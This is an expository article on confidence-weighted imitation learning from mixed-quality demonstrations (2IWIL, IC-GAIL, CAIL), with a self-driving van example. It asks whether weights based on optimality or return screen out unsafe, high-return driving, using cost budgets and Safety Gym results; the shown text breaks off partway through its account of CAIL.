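# Confidence-weighted imitation learning from mixed-quality demonstrations, and whether it screens out unsafe behavior

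## Imitation, mixed demonstrations and the meaning of safe

Imitation learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying recordings of a person or another program doing it. Engineers use it when good performance is easier to show than to describe, as with driving a car or moving a robot's arm. Each recording is called a demonstration (or trajectory), and whoever or whatever produced it is the demonstrator. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation.

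Much of the theory of imitation learning assumes that the demonstrators are experts, but real datasets rarely come only from experts. One family of methods therefore estimates how reliable each demonstration is and gives the less reliable ones less weight in training. Researchers developed these methods mostly to improve performance. Whether the same weights also keep dangerous behavior out of the policy is a separate question, and stating it precisely requires a few definitions.

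Suppose a delivery company wants to train a self-driving van on driving logs from its existing fleet. Most of its drivers are careful and punctual. Some are clumsy. They miss turns, hesitate at junctions and arrive late, but they endanger nobody. A few are reckless and finish their rounds first because they speed and run red lights.

Tesla has worked with logs of this kind. A biography of Elon Musk that Greenspun (2023) quotes at length describes a neural network that had analyzed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars by early 2023. Human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network only on the clips that met that standard. This is the crudest form of weighting, which gives clips that pass a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero.

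A star rating combines several qualities in one number, though. A passenger who gives five stars liked a ride that was quick, smooth and, as far as they noticed, safe. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page on where the company's driver-assistance system departs from the regulation R171, also groups these qualities together when it describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Quality and safety often do go together, but speeding makes a trip quicker and more dangerous.

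### States, actions and where a policy goes

At each time step the van is in some state $s$ (its position, its speed, the traffic around it) and takes an action $a$ (steering, braking), and the environment then moves it to a new state. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward $r(s,a)$ measures how well the task is going at each step, for example by the van's progress along the route. The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. Many papers multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

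Imitation theory rests on one further quantity, the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it as a product of two factors:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s), \qquad\text{where}\quad d_\pi(s)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,{\Pr}_\pi(s_t=s).$$

The factor $d_\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$ under the policy, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy then takes action $a$. If a van makes an expected 8 discounted visits to the state "red light ahead" and drives on in 5% of them, the pair "red light, drive on" has an occupancy of 0.4. Multiplying the measure by $1-\gamma$ makes it sum to one, so it becomes a probability distribution.

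Ho and Ermon use two facts about the occupancy measure. First, each policy has exactly one occupancy measure and each valid measure belongs to exactly one policy, so matching a demonstrator's measure amounts to matching the demonstrator's behavior. Second, the expected total of any per-step quantity $q$ is $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,q(s,a)$, whether $q$ is reward, red lights run or pedestrians frightened. A policy that copies a demonstrator perfectly will therefore have the same expected return and cause the same expected harm as the demonstrator, even if the training data contain no record of either.

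The same holds for pooled logs. The set of valid occupancy measures is convex, so an average of several drivers' measures is the measure of some single policy. Imitation by itself reproduces this average and doesn't tend to make it better or worse. If one driver in ten runs three red lights per shift and the others run none, a perfect imitator of the pool runs an average of 0.3 per shift, ignoring discounting and assuming shifts of equal length.

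### Behavioral cloning and GAIL

The simplest way to imitate is behavioral cloning. It treats the logs as a supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and the demonstrators' actions as the correct answers, and it chooses the policy that minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a|s)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to the actions in the logs. Every logged step counts once, whoever was at the wheel, and a weighted version only has to multiply each step's loss by a number.

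Behavioral cloning needs no contact with the environment, which is an advantage when the environment is a public road. Its known weakness is compounding error. A small mistake puts the van in a slightly unusual situation, for which the logs have fewer examples, so the next mistake is likely to be larger. Ho and Ermon therefore say the method tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

Their own method, generative adversarial imitation learning or GAIL, works on the occupancy measure instead. It trains two neural networks against each other: the policy $\pi$ and a discriminator $D$, a classifier that gives every state-action pair a number between 0 and 1. The objective is

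$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log D(s,a)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\log\left(1-D(s,a)\right)\right]-\lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrators' policy, $H(\pi)$ measures how random the learner's actions are, and $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much that randomness counts. Training alternates between two updates. One adjusts the discriminator so that its output is near 1 on pairs from the learner and near 0 on pairs from the demonstrations. The other runs the current policy in the environment and adjusts it by reinforcement learning, with $-\log D(s,a)$ as the reward. A pair that the discriminator scores at 0.9, as almost certainly the learner's, earns about 0.11, while a pair scored at 0.1 earns about 2.3. The policy thus drifts toward behavior that the discriminator cannot tell from the demonstrations.

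(Ho and Ermon call $\log D$ a "cost function", following the habit in inverse reinforcement learning of writing reward with its sign reversed. That cost has nothing to do with harm, which is the sense the word carries in safety research and from here on.)

What a perfect discriminator would output follows from a standard result, which *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) restates as a lemma. With $p_\pi$ and $p_E$ for the normalized occupancy measures of learner and demonstrators, it is

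$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{p_\pi(s,a)}{p_\pi(s,a)+p_E(s,a)}.$$

The optimal discriminator's output, $D^*$, is one half wherever the learner and the demonstrations produce a state-action pair equally often. If the learner stops at every red light but the drivers in the logs sometimes run them, the pair "red light, drive on" appears only in the logs. $D^*$ is then 0 for that pair, and the reward for running the light becomes as large as the network can make it. GAIL therefore pushes the learner to imitate the reckless driving in the data as strongly as the careful driving.

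GAIL performed well when Ho and Ermon compared it with behavioral cloning and two older methods on nine simulated control tasks. With a simulated humanoid body, behavioral cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size tested. On the Reacher task, behavioral cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. But all the demonstrations for a task came from an expert policy trained on that task's score, and the comparison used the same score, so these experiments didn't test mixed-quality data or harm. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the environment as training the expert from rewards had. For the vans, this would mean letting half-trained policies drive in traffic, which is one reason much work on safe imitation is done offline, using only recorded data.

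Later papers state explicitly that imitation learning depends on good data. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) notes, as a weakness of GAIL, that suboptimal demonstrations produce a suboptimal policy. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) makes a similar point about safety, noting that offline imitation learning implicitly assumes the experts behaved safely.

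### Cost and the cost budget

To say what "safely" means, researchers mostly use the constrained Markov decision process. It adds to the reward a separate number, the cost $c(s,a)$, which counts harm or rule-breaking at each step. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, the cost is by default 1 whenever the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or knocking a vase, and 0 otherwise. If $R(\tau)$ is the return of a trajectory $\tau$ and $C(\tau)$ its total cost, the problem in the notation of *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is

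$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[C(\tau)\right]\le\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost budget. A policy is safe if its expected total cost stays within the budget and unsafe if it does not, whatever it earns. There can be several costs, each with a budget of its own.

Keeping average cost within a budget is a weaker guarantee than the everyday word "safe" suggests. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a budget above zero permits some harm. And because the constraint applies to an average, a policy that incurs a cost of 0 on half its trips and 2 on the rest satisfies a budget of 1, even though half the trips exceed it. The budgeted average remains the usual standard, but Ray and colleagues list stricter variants, including limits on the probability of going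 over budget, on the average of the worst cases, and on each state separately.

A designer who subtracts the harm from the reward to keep a single number has to choose the size of the penalty. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out the right size from the safety requirement before running the training. Suppose running a red light saves the van a minute. If the penalty is worth half a minute, the van still gains by breaking the rule. If the penalty is enormous and the van incurs it merely for coming close to other traffic, the best policy may be to stay in the depot. A budget lets the designer state the requirement directly and leaves the algorithm to find the penalty, for instance by raising it during training while the policy is over budget and lowering it once the policy is under budget. Safety requirements also tend to have a point at which they are met, beyond which reducing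 harm further achieves nothing useful, and the budget marks that point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise says that penalties can encourage safe behavior but rarely guarantee it.

The Safety Gym results show how widely return and safety can diverge. Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 environments and measured both return and constraint violation relative to PPO, an ordinary algorithm that was trained only on the reward.

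| Training method | Return | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, reward only | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| PPO with an adaptive penalty on cost | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO with an adaptive penalty on cost | 0.331 | 0.018 |

The agents with the highest returns were the unsafe ones, and bringing their violations close to zero reduced their returns by about two thirds or more. The gap is this large in large part because the designers deliberately filled the environments with things to avoid, so its size is weak evidence about driving on roads. The result still shows that a high return does not guarantee safety.

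Ray and colleagues address the objection that someone still has to write the cost function. A mistake there produces an unsafe agent, so the constraint may only move the problem of specifying what people want. They answer that a cost function can be learned from human data, just as a reward function can, and should transfer better between tasks, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building. I see no reason to think this settles the objection, but it explains why separating costs from rewards is useful even when nobody trusts the first draft of the cost function. With imitation, the difficulty starts earlier because driving logs usually contain neither rewards nor costs. The budget there is primarily a standard for judging the policy afterwards.

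### Four kinds of demonstration

The vans' trips fall into four kinds, depending on whether return and cost are each high or low. A return is high if it is close to what the best available policy would achieve, and a cost is high if it is above the budget.

| | Low cost (within budget) | High cost (over budget) |
|---|---|---|
| **High return** | Careful and capable: on time, stops at red lights | Capable but reckless: first to finish, runs red lights |
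| **Low return** | Clumsy but safe: late, lost, harms nobody | Clumsy and unsafe: late, and scrapes a cyclist on the way |

"Suboptimal" describes the bottom row of the table and "unsafe" the right-hand column, so only the trip that scrapes the cyclist is both. Papers on imperfect demonstrations have drawn their examples from different cells. Wu and colleagues point to professional basketball, where teams lose the ball 14.3 times a game through lapses of attention and similar errors, which hurt no one. Burnwal and colleagues point to drivers who run red lights. They call capable but reckless demonstrations "non-preferred", and reserve the term for trajectories that earn a high return while breaking several constraints by a large margin. They also stress that real high-return data include every degree of constraint violation in between, so the data don't divide into safe and unsafe as sharply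 as the table does.

The top row needs a qualification. If speeding and running lights save time, a reckless driver earns the highest return, and the careful driver is slightly suboptimal by comparison. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks its constraints strictly below every agent that keeps them. Their rule places the clumsy but safe driver above the reckless one, while ranking by return alone places the reckless driver higher.

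A confidence score, the usual source of the weights, estimates the probability that a step or a demonstration comes from the optimal policy. Which of the four kinds a low score removes therefore depends on what the grader considers optimal. A person who grades by punctuality will give low scores to late drivers, including those who harmed nobody, and high scores to the drivers who ran the lights. If the grader also counts staying within the budget as part of driving well, the reckless drivers will get low scores too.

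## Confidence as the probability that behavior is optimal

In 2019, Wu and colleagues defined the confidence score as the probability that behavior is optimal. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) credits them with the first study of weighting in imitation learning.

Wu and colleagues start from the idea that judging a performance is easier than giving one. Playing basketball well takes fast decisions and fine control of the fingers, while recognizing good play only takes knowledge of the game, so ordinary fans could do the scoring. Wu and colleagues suggest two ways to collect the scores. Several people can each judge whether a clip is optimal, and the share who say yes becomes the score, so seven yeses out of ten give 0.7. If a yes or no is too hard, one person can instead rate the clip from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

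### What the score measures

Write $x$ for a single step, meaning one state-action pair $(s,a)$. Wu and colleagues assume that the logs mix steps from one optimal policy with steps from any number of non-optimal policies. If $p_{\text{opt}}$ is the normalized occupancy measure of the optimal policy and $p_{\text{non}}$ is the weighted average of the others, the logs follow the distribution

$$p(x)=\alpha\,p_{\text{opt}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{non}}(x),$$

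where $\alpha$ is the share of steps that the optimal policy produced. Each step has a hidden label $y$, which is $+1$ if the optimal policy produced the step and $-1$ if another policy did. The confidence score is the probability of the first case given the step, and Bayes' rule turns it into a ratio:

$$r(x)=\Pr(y=+1\mid x)=\frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{opt}}(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The score compares how often the optimal driver takes a step with how often the other drivers do. It is close to 1 if the optimal driver takes the step far more often, and 0 if only the others take it. A step that all drivers take equally often, such as holding the lane on an empty road, scores exactly $\alpha$, even if it is faultless.

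Human graders may well give a different number. Ten people who watch a van hold its lane would probably all call its driving optimal, which would make the score 1 instead of $\alpha$. Training would then give too much weight to the easy stretches of road. Wu and colleagues did not use human graders in their experiments, so the size of this mismatch is unknown.

### Reweighting the logs

Solving the ratio for $p_{\text{opt}}$ gives the identity on which the whole method rests:

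$$p_{\text{opt}}(x)=\frac{r(x)\,p(x)}{\alpha}.$$

Every term on the right-hand side is available. Steps drawn at random from the logs are samples from $p$, the graders supply $r$, and $\alpha$ is the average of $r$ over the logs. An engineer can therefore reconstruct the optimal driver's behavior without any log that is known to be optimal.

Suppose the vans' logs contain only three kinds of step. Half are clean passes through a junction, with a confidence of 0.9. Another 30% are hesitations at a clear junction, with a confidence of 0.4, and the remaining 20% are wrong turns, with a confidence of 0.1. The average confidence is

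$$\alpha = 0.5\times0.9+0.3\times0.4+0.2\times0.1=0.45+0.12+0.02=0.59.$$

Dividing each of the three products by 0.59 gives the optimal driver's shares.

| Kind of step | Share of the logs, $p$ | Confidence, $r$ | Weight, $r/\alpha$ | Reweighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pass | 0.50 | 0.9 | 1.53 | 0.76 |
| Hesitation | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Wrong turn | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

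(The last column adds up to 0.99 because of rounding.) Wrong turns fall from 20% of the data to about 3%. Some remain because a confidence of 0.1 means that the optimal driver made one in ten of the wrong turns in the logs. If the scores are right, wrong turns also make up about 3% of the optimal driver's behavior.

Small grading errors matter most at the low end of the scale. If the graders had given wrong turns 0.2 instead of 0.1, the share of wrong turns would have nearly doubled, to 6.6%. Giving clean passes 0.8 instead of 0.9 would have lowered their share only from 76% to 74%.

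The arithmetic is the same whatever behavior the rows describe. If the third row had described running red lights, and graders who cared about speed had scored it at 0.9, reweighting would have raised its share from 20% to 24%.

### From the identity to a weighted GAIL

GAIL's discriminator needs an average over the optimal policy's steps, and the logs only offer an average over the mixture. The identity converts one into the other. For any function $f$ of a step,

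$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{opt}}}[f(x)]=\sum_x p_{\text{opt}}(x)f(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\,f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}f(x)\right].$$

Statisticians call this importance weighting. Wu and colleagues apply it to the demonstration term of GAIL, with $f(x)=\log(1-D(x))$, and get

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\pi}\left[\log D(x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\log\left(1-D(x)\right)\right].$$

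In the example, a clean pass now counts as 1.53 steps in the discriminator's training, and a wrong turn counts as 0.17. The weights average one, so the demonstrations have the same total weight relative to the learner's own steps as in ordinary GAIL. The best possible discriminator becomes $p_\pi/(p_\pi+p_{\text{opt}})$, as if the optimal driver had produced all the logs.

The same substitution gives weighted behavioral cloning, which weights each step by $r/\alpha$. Wu and colleagues note that their approach extends easily to other imitation methods, although they tested it only with GAIL.

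Confidence serves here as a weight on the data to be matched. An engineer could instead use it as a reward and train the van to collect as much confidence as possible, but this would generally produce a different policy. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a transformed version of the score as a reward in *Imitating the Imperfect*, and they point out that a policy can then get more reward by concentrating on a few high-scoring steps than by behaving as the optimal policy does. They prove that the reward-maximizing policy and the optimal policy coincide under an extra condition that rules out such concentration. In the example, a policy trained to maximize confidence, if it could choose freely among the three kinds of step, would make only clean passes, whereas the weighted GAIL objective trains the policy to match the 76, 20 and 3% in the table.

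### Predicting the missing scores

Scoring every step of a fleet's logs would take too long, so Wu and colleagues assume that graders score only a small random sample of $n_c$ steps and leave $n_u$ steps unscored. The scored steps alone would give an estimate of the weighted objective that is correct on average but very noisy. Their first method, two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), therefore fills in the missing scores before imitation begins.

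It first estimates $\alpha$ as the mean of the available scores. It then trains a classifier $g$ to tell optimal steps from non-optimal ones, where a large positive $g(x)$ means "optimal" and a large negative one means "non-optimal". With a loss $\ell$ that is small when its argument is large and positive, the quantity to minimize is the standard classification risk

$$R(g)=\sum_x\Big(\alpha\,p_{\text{opt}}(x)\,\ell(g(x))+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{non}}(x)\,\ell(-g(x))\Big).$$

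Nobody has separate samples from $p_{\text{opt}}$ and $p_{\text{non}}$, so the risk needs rewriting. The identity above replaces the first distribution, and its mirror image, $p_{\text{non}}(x)=(1-r(x))\,p(x)/(1-\alpha)$, replaces the second. Both class shares cancel, which leaves

$$R(g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[r(x)\,\ell(g(x))+(1-r(x))\,\ell(-g(x))\right].$$

A step with a score of 0.9 thus counts as nine tenths of an optimal example and one tenth of a non-optimal one. This version still uses only scored steps. To bring in the others, Wu and colleagues add and subtract $\beta\,\ell(-g(x))$, where $\beta$ is any number between 0 and 1:

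$$R(g)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}\Big[r\big(\ell(g(x))-\ell(-g(x))\big)+(1-\beta)\,\ell(-g(x))\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{unscored}}\Big[\beta\,\ell(-g(x))\Big].$$

They call this the semi-conf risk. It is valid because $\ell(-g(x))$ doesn't involve the score, so its averages over scored and unscored steps estimate the same number. Changing $\beta$ therefore affects how much the estimate fluctuates but not the expected risk. At $\beta=0$, the estimate uses only the scored steps.

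The formula for the $\beta$ that minimizes variance contains a covariance that takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues assume this covariance is small and set $\beta=n_u/(n_c+n_u)$. With this choice, the two $\ell(-g)$ terms merge into a plain average over all the steps, scored or not. In effect, the loss counts every step in the logs as non-optimal, and the scored steps correct this in proportion to their confidence.

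The correction can fail when few steps are scored. If graders score a fifth of the steps, $\beta$ is 0.8, and the coefficient of $\ell(-g(x))$ for a scored step is $1-\beta-r=0.2-r$, which is negative whenever the confidence $r$ is above 0.2. A flexible network can then drive the estimated risk below zero by making $g$ very large on a few scored steps, although the true risk can never be negative. Wu and colleagues saw this in early trials and fixed it by grouping the terms in $\ell(-g)$ and replacing their sum with zero whenever it is negative.

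They also prove a bound on how far the trained classifier's risk can exceed the best achievable. Apart from terms for the flexibility of the classifier, it shrinks with

$$(3-\beta)\,n_c^{-1/2}+\beta\,n_u^{-1/2}.$$

Since $\beta$ is at most 1, the factor in front of $n_c^{-1/2}$ is at least 2. More unscored logs can therefore remove the second term, but only more scores from the graders can reduce the first. If both sets grow, the whole bound goes to zero, so the predicted scores approach the true ones.

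### Why the classifier must output a probability

The reweighting identity holds only if $r$ is a probability, so the classifier must estimate probabilities, not just assign examples to the correct class as many classifiers do. Wu and colleagues therefore require a strictly proper composite loss. "Strictly proper" means that the expected loss is minimized only at the true probability. "Composite" means that the classifier may output any real number, which a fixed function converts into the probability.

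The logistic loss $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ meets the requirement. For a step with true confidence $r$, the expected loss is

$$r\log\left(1+e^{-g}\right)+(1-r)\log\left(1+e^{g}\right).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $g$ to zero gives $1/(1+e^{-g})=r$, so applying this function, the sigmoid, to the classifier's output recovers the confidence. The squared and exponential losses also qualify.

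With the hinge loss used by support vector machines, $\ell(z)=\max(0,1-z)$, the confidence cannot be recovered from the classifier's output. The expected loss is lowest at $g=1$ for every $r$ above one half and at $g=-1$ for every $r$ below, so a step with a confidence of 0.51 gets the same output as one with 0.99. In the vans' example, a hinge classifier would output $+1$ for clean passes and $-1$ for both hesitations and wrong turns. If these outputs were read as confidences of 1, 0 and 0, the reweighted data would contain only clean passes. It would leave out the hesitations, which make up a fifth of the optimal driver's steps, and the van would have no example of when to wait.

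2IWIL trains a classifier with a suitable loss, uses it to predict a score for every unscored step, and then runs the weighted GAIL on all the logs together. The scores stay fixed from then on, so any classifier mistakes carry over into the imitation.

### IC-GAIL: matching the whole mixture

Wu and colleagues designed their second method, generative adversarial imitation learning with imperfect demonstration and confidence (IC-GAIL), to avoid this build-up of errors by not predicting the missing scores. It leaves the logs unchanged and mixes poor driving into the learner's data.

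The learner's distribution $p_\pi$ is diluted with non-optimal steps in the same proportion as in the logs:

$$p'(x)=\alpha\,p_\pi(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{non}}(x).$$

GAIL-style training then makes $p'$ match $p$. The non-optimal parts of the two mixtures are identical, so they can match only if the rest does too, and Wu and colleagues prove that the optimum is reached exactly when $p_\pi=p_{\text{opt}}$. Samples from $p_{\text{non}}$ come from the scored steps, weighted by the doubt $1-r$ instead of the confidence. The objective is

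$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log(1-D(x))\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\pi}\left[\log D(x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}\left[(1-r)\log D(x)\right].$$

For example, wrong turns make up 0.20 of the vans' logs. The last term supplies $0.2\times0.9=0.18$ on the learner's side, which leaves 0.02 for the learner to contribute. Clean passes make up 0.50 of the logs, and the last term supplies only 0.05, so the learner has to contribute 0.45. Dividing both contributions by $\alpha=0.59$ gives the earlier figures of 3% wrong turns and 76% clean passes.

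Learning with this method slows when $\alpha$ is small. If only a few steps in the logs are optimal, the learner makes up only a small part of its own mixture, so its behavior barely affects the discriminator. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the reward approaches $\log 2$ for every step, good or bad, and no longer guides the learner. In 2IWIL, $\alpha$ only normalizes the weights and doesn't slow learning in this way.

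Wu and colleagues respond by setting a floor. They replace the learner's share $\alpha$ by $\lambda=\max(\tau,\alpha)$, with $\tau=0.7$ in all their experiments, and scale down the non-optimal part to $1-\lambda$. They acknowledge that this biases the objective, and that $\tau=1$ turns it back into ordinary GAIL on the unfiltered logs. The bias is easy to work out. When the floor applies, the mixtures match if

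$$p_\pi=\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\,p_{\text{opt}}+\frac{\lambda-\alpha}{\lambda}\,p_{\text{non}}.$$

For the vans, with $\alpha=0.59$ and $\lambda=0.7$, wrong turns would make up 9.8% of the learner's steps instead of 3.4%. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, where $\alpha$ was about a third, only 48% of the exact solution's behavior would be optimal, but they report that IC-GAIL reached near-optimal returns in four of five tasks. Either training found a better policy than the exact solution of its objective, or the non-optimal policies already earned high returns. In both cases, the proof that the learner ends up at $p_{\text{opt}}$ no longer applies with the floor in place.

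Wu and colleagues report that IC-GAIL learns more slowly than 2IWIL but ends up performing better. They recommend 2IWIL when interaction with the environment has to be limited, as it would be for vans practicing in traffic.

### The experiments

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simple bodies learn to run, walk, hop or swim. For each task, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning until it performed well, and called it optimal. They also kept two versions from earlier in the training. The three policies contributed equal numbers of steps, so $\alpha$ was about a third.

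A classifier, not people, scored a random 20% of the steps. The researchers had trained it beforehand on the demonstration data, so a high score meant that a step resembled the behavior of the fully trained policy rather than that of its half-trained predecessors.

| Task | Scored steps | Unscored steps | Return of optimal policy | Return of random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 500 | 2,000 | 3,467 | −288 |
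| Walker2d | 400 | 1,600 | 3,694 | 2 |
| Ant | 120 | 480 | 4,143 | −72 |
| Swimmer | 5 | 20 | 349 | 2 |
| Hopper | 4 | 16 | 3,251 | 18 |

Wu and colleagues used three baselines: ordinary GAIL on all the steps, ordinary GAIL on only the scored steps, and weighted GAIL on only the scored steps. They rescaled the returns so that 0 is the random policy's return and 1 is the optimal policy's, and ran everything with five random seeds.

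Both new methods beat all three baselines by a large margin. Weighted GAIL also beat unweighted GAIL on the same scored steps in every task, which is the clearest evidence that the weights help, because the two differed only in the weights. But weighted GAIL reached only about 0.2 on Walker2d and at least 0.4 on the other tasks, so a few scored steps weren't enough by themselves. The new methods also gained less on Walker2d than elsewhere, which Wu and colleagues attribute to too little confidence information. On HalfCheetah, the discriminator got stuck partway through training, which limited every method's performance.

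Another test on Ant used all, 60% or 20% of the unscored steps. Both methods improved with more of these steps, and Wu and colleagues give a different reason for each. In 2IWIL, the extra steps make the classifier's risk estimate less noisy. In IC-GAIL, they also guide the learner's exploration. The learner picks up roughly the right behavior from the unscored logs and refines it using the scores.

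To simulate unreliable graders, they also added random noise to the scores on Ant, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2. Performance held up well, and they conclude that the methods are robust enough for human labelers. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion because it covers only random errors. The scores enter both the semi-conf risk and the IC-GAIL objective linearly, so independent errors that average zero largely cancel out over many steps, but errors that all graders share do not. If everyone who rates the vans is too generous to fast drivers, the fast drivers' weights will be too high however many people do the rating.

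Wu and colleagues measured only return, not cost or harm. Their non-optimal demonstrations came from less skilled policies that hadn't finished learning. The results therefore show that weighting can raise the return of a policy that learns from a mixture of skilled and less skilled behavior. They provide no evidence either way about how weighting affects imitation of a demonstrator who earns a high return by dangerous means.

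Mathematically, $y$ could stand for something other than optimality. Wu and colleagues suggest treating confidence as an indicator of whatever property a designer wants. In their example of generating soluble chemicals, a formula that estimates solubility would supply the scores.

### The cost of the labels

Later researchers mostly accepted the weighting but objected to the labels. Wang, Du and Xu say the assumption that someone has scored a fraction of the demonstrations by hand is strong and hard to satisfy in practice. They add that annotators may disagree about what counts as good. Two years earlier, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had objected in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations* that such information has to come from an oracle, a source that can be relied on to know the answer.

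One response is to reuse confidence scores from a related environment, as Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022) do in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*. They train a confidence predictor on scored demonstrations from one environment and apply it to unscored demonstrations from the other. To make the predictor transfer, they map partial trajectories from both environments into a shared representation in which the two sets look alike. In three simulated environments and a reaching task with a real robot, their policies had the highest expected return of the methods they compared.

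Other methods learn the confidence scores during training. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) adjusts them according to how well the resulting policy does on a second, outer loss, and some methods need no confidence labels. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) weights demonstrations by feasibility rather than optimality, reducing the influence of those that the robot's body cannot carry out.

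*Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) repairs poor demonstrations instead of giving them less weight. It adds noise to them until their flaws are hard to make out, then removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on a few optimal demonstrations. On four MuJoCo tasks with heavily disturbed demonstrations, GAIL trained on the repaired data outperformed 2IWIL and IC-GAIL. The experiments again measured return, and the paper's impact statement leaves the safety of learning from such data to further work.

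Confidence labels do seem to help when they are available. Wang, Du and Xu compared 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, which use these labels, with their own label-free method and two methods that learn from rankings of trajectories. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL did clearly better than the ranking methods, and 2IWIL did only slightly worse than the label-free method on Ant and Walker2d. But Wang, Du and Xu had no human graders either. They used the normalized reward of the policy that produced each demonstration as its confidence score, so return directly determined the weight.

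## Confidence estimated without confidence labels

When nobody supplies confidence scores, a method needs other evidence of good driving. Researchers have used rankings of a few trajectories, a small reference set of trusted demonstrations, the predictions of the policy being trained, and the shape of the movement. The choice of evidence determines which of the van drivers get a low weight.

Many of these methods use weighted behavioral cloning, which Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, write with a weight $w(s,a)$ for each step:

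$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log\pi(a|s)\cdot w(s,a)\right].$$

### Rankings of a few trajectories

A dispatcher who can't score a trip can often still say which of two trips went better. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, introduces CAIL, a method that uses a few such comparisons to assign a weight to every step in the logs.

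Zhang and colleagues call the weight a confidence, but they define it by its effect and not as a probability. If $p$ is the distribution of steps in the logs, multiplying it by the weights gives the distribution of a new policy $\pi_w$:

$$p_{\pi_w}(s,a)=w(s,a)\,p(s,a).$$

The best confidence is the one whose policy has the highest expected return $J$:

$$w^*=\arg\max_w J(\pi_w).$$

If the logs contain every step that the optimal policy takes, the solution is $w^*=p_{\text{opt}}/p$, the same weight $r/\alpha$ that 2IWIL computes from labeled scores. If some of those steps are missing, $w^*$ yields the best policy that can be built from the available steps, so CAIL can work without any optimal demonstrations. Under this definition, the best confidence favors reckless drivers who speed if speeding raises the return.

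Nobody can compute $w^*$ directly, because the reward is unknown. CAIL approximates it with two losses. The inner loss $L_{\text{in}}$ is that of an ordinary imitation method, applied to the weighted logs, and minimizing it gives the parameters $\theta^*(w)$. The outer loss $L_{\text{out}}$ measures how well the result agrees with the ranking, and the weights should minimize it:

$$\theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim w\,p}\left[L_{\text{in}}(s,a;\theta)\right],\qquad \min_w\;L_{\text{out}}(\theta^*(w)).$$

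Solving this exactly would mean training an imitator to convergence for every small change in the weights. Zhang and colleagues take a single gradient step each time instead, which leaves a loop of three lines, with learning rates $\mu$ and $\nu$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\theta' &= \theta_\tau-\mu\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,w_\tau)\\
w_{\tau+1} &= w_\tau-\nu\,\nabla_w L_{\text{out}}(\theta')\\
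\theta_{\tau+1} &= \theta_\tau-\mu\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,w_{\tau+1})
\end{aligned}$$

The first line computes the result of one trial training step with the current weights. The second line changes the weights so that this result would agree better with the ranking. The third line goes back to the starting point and takes the training step with the new weights.

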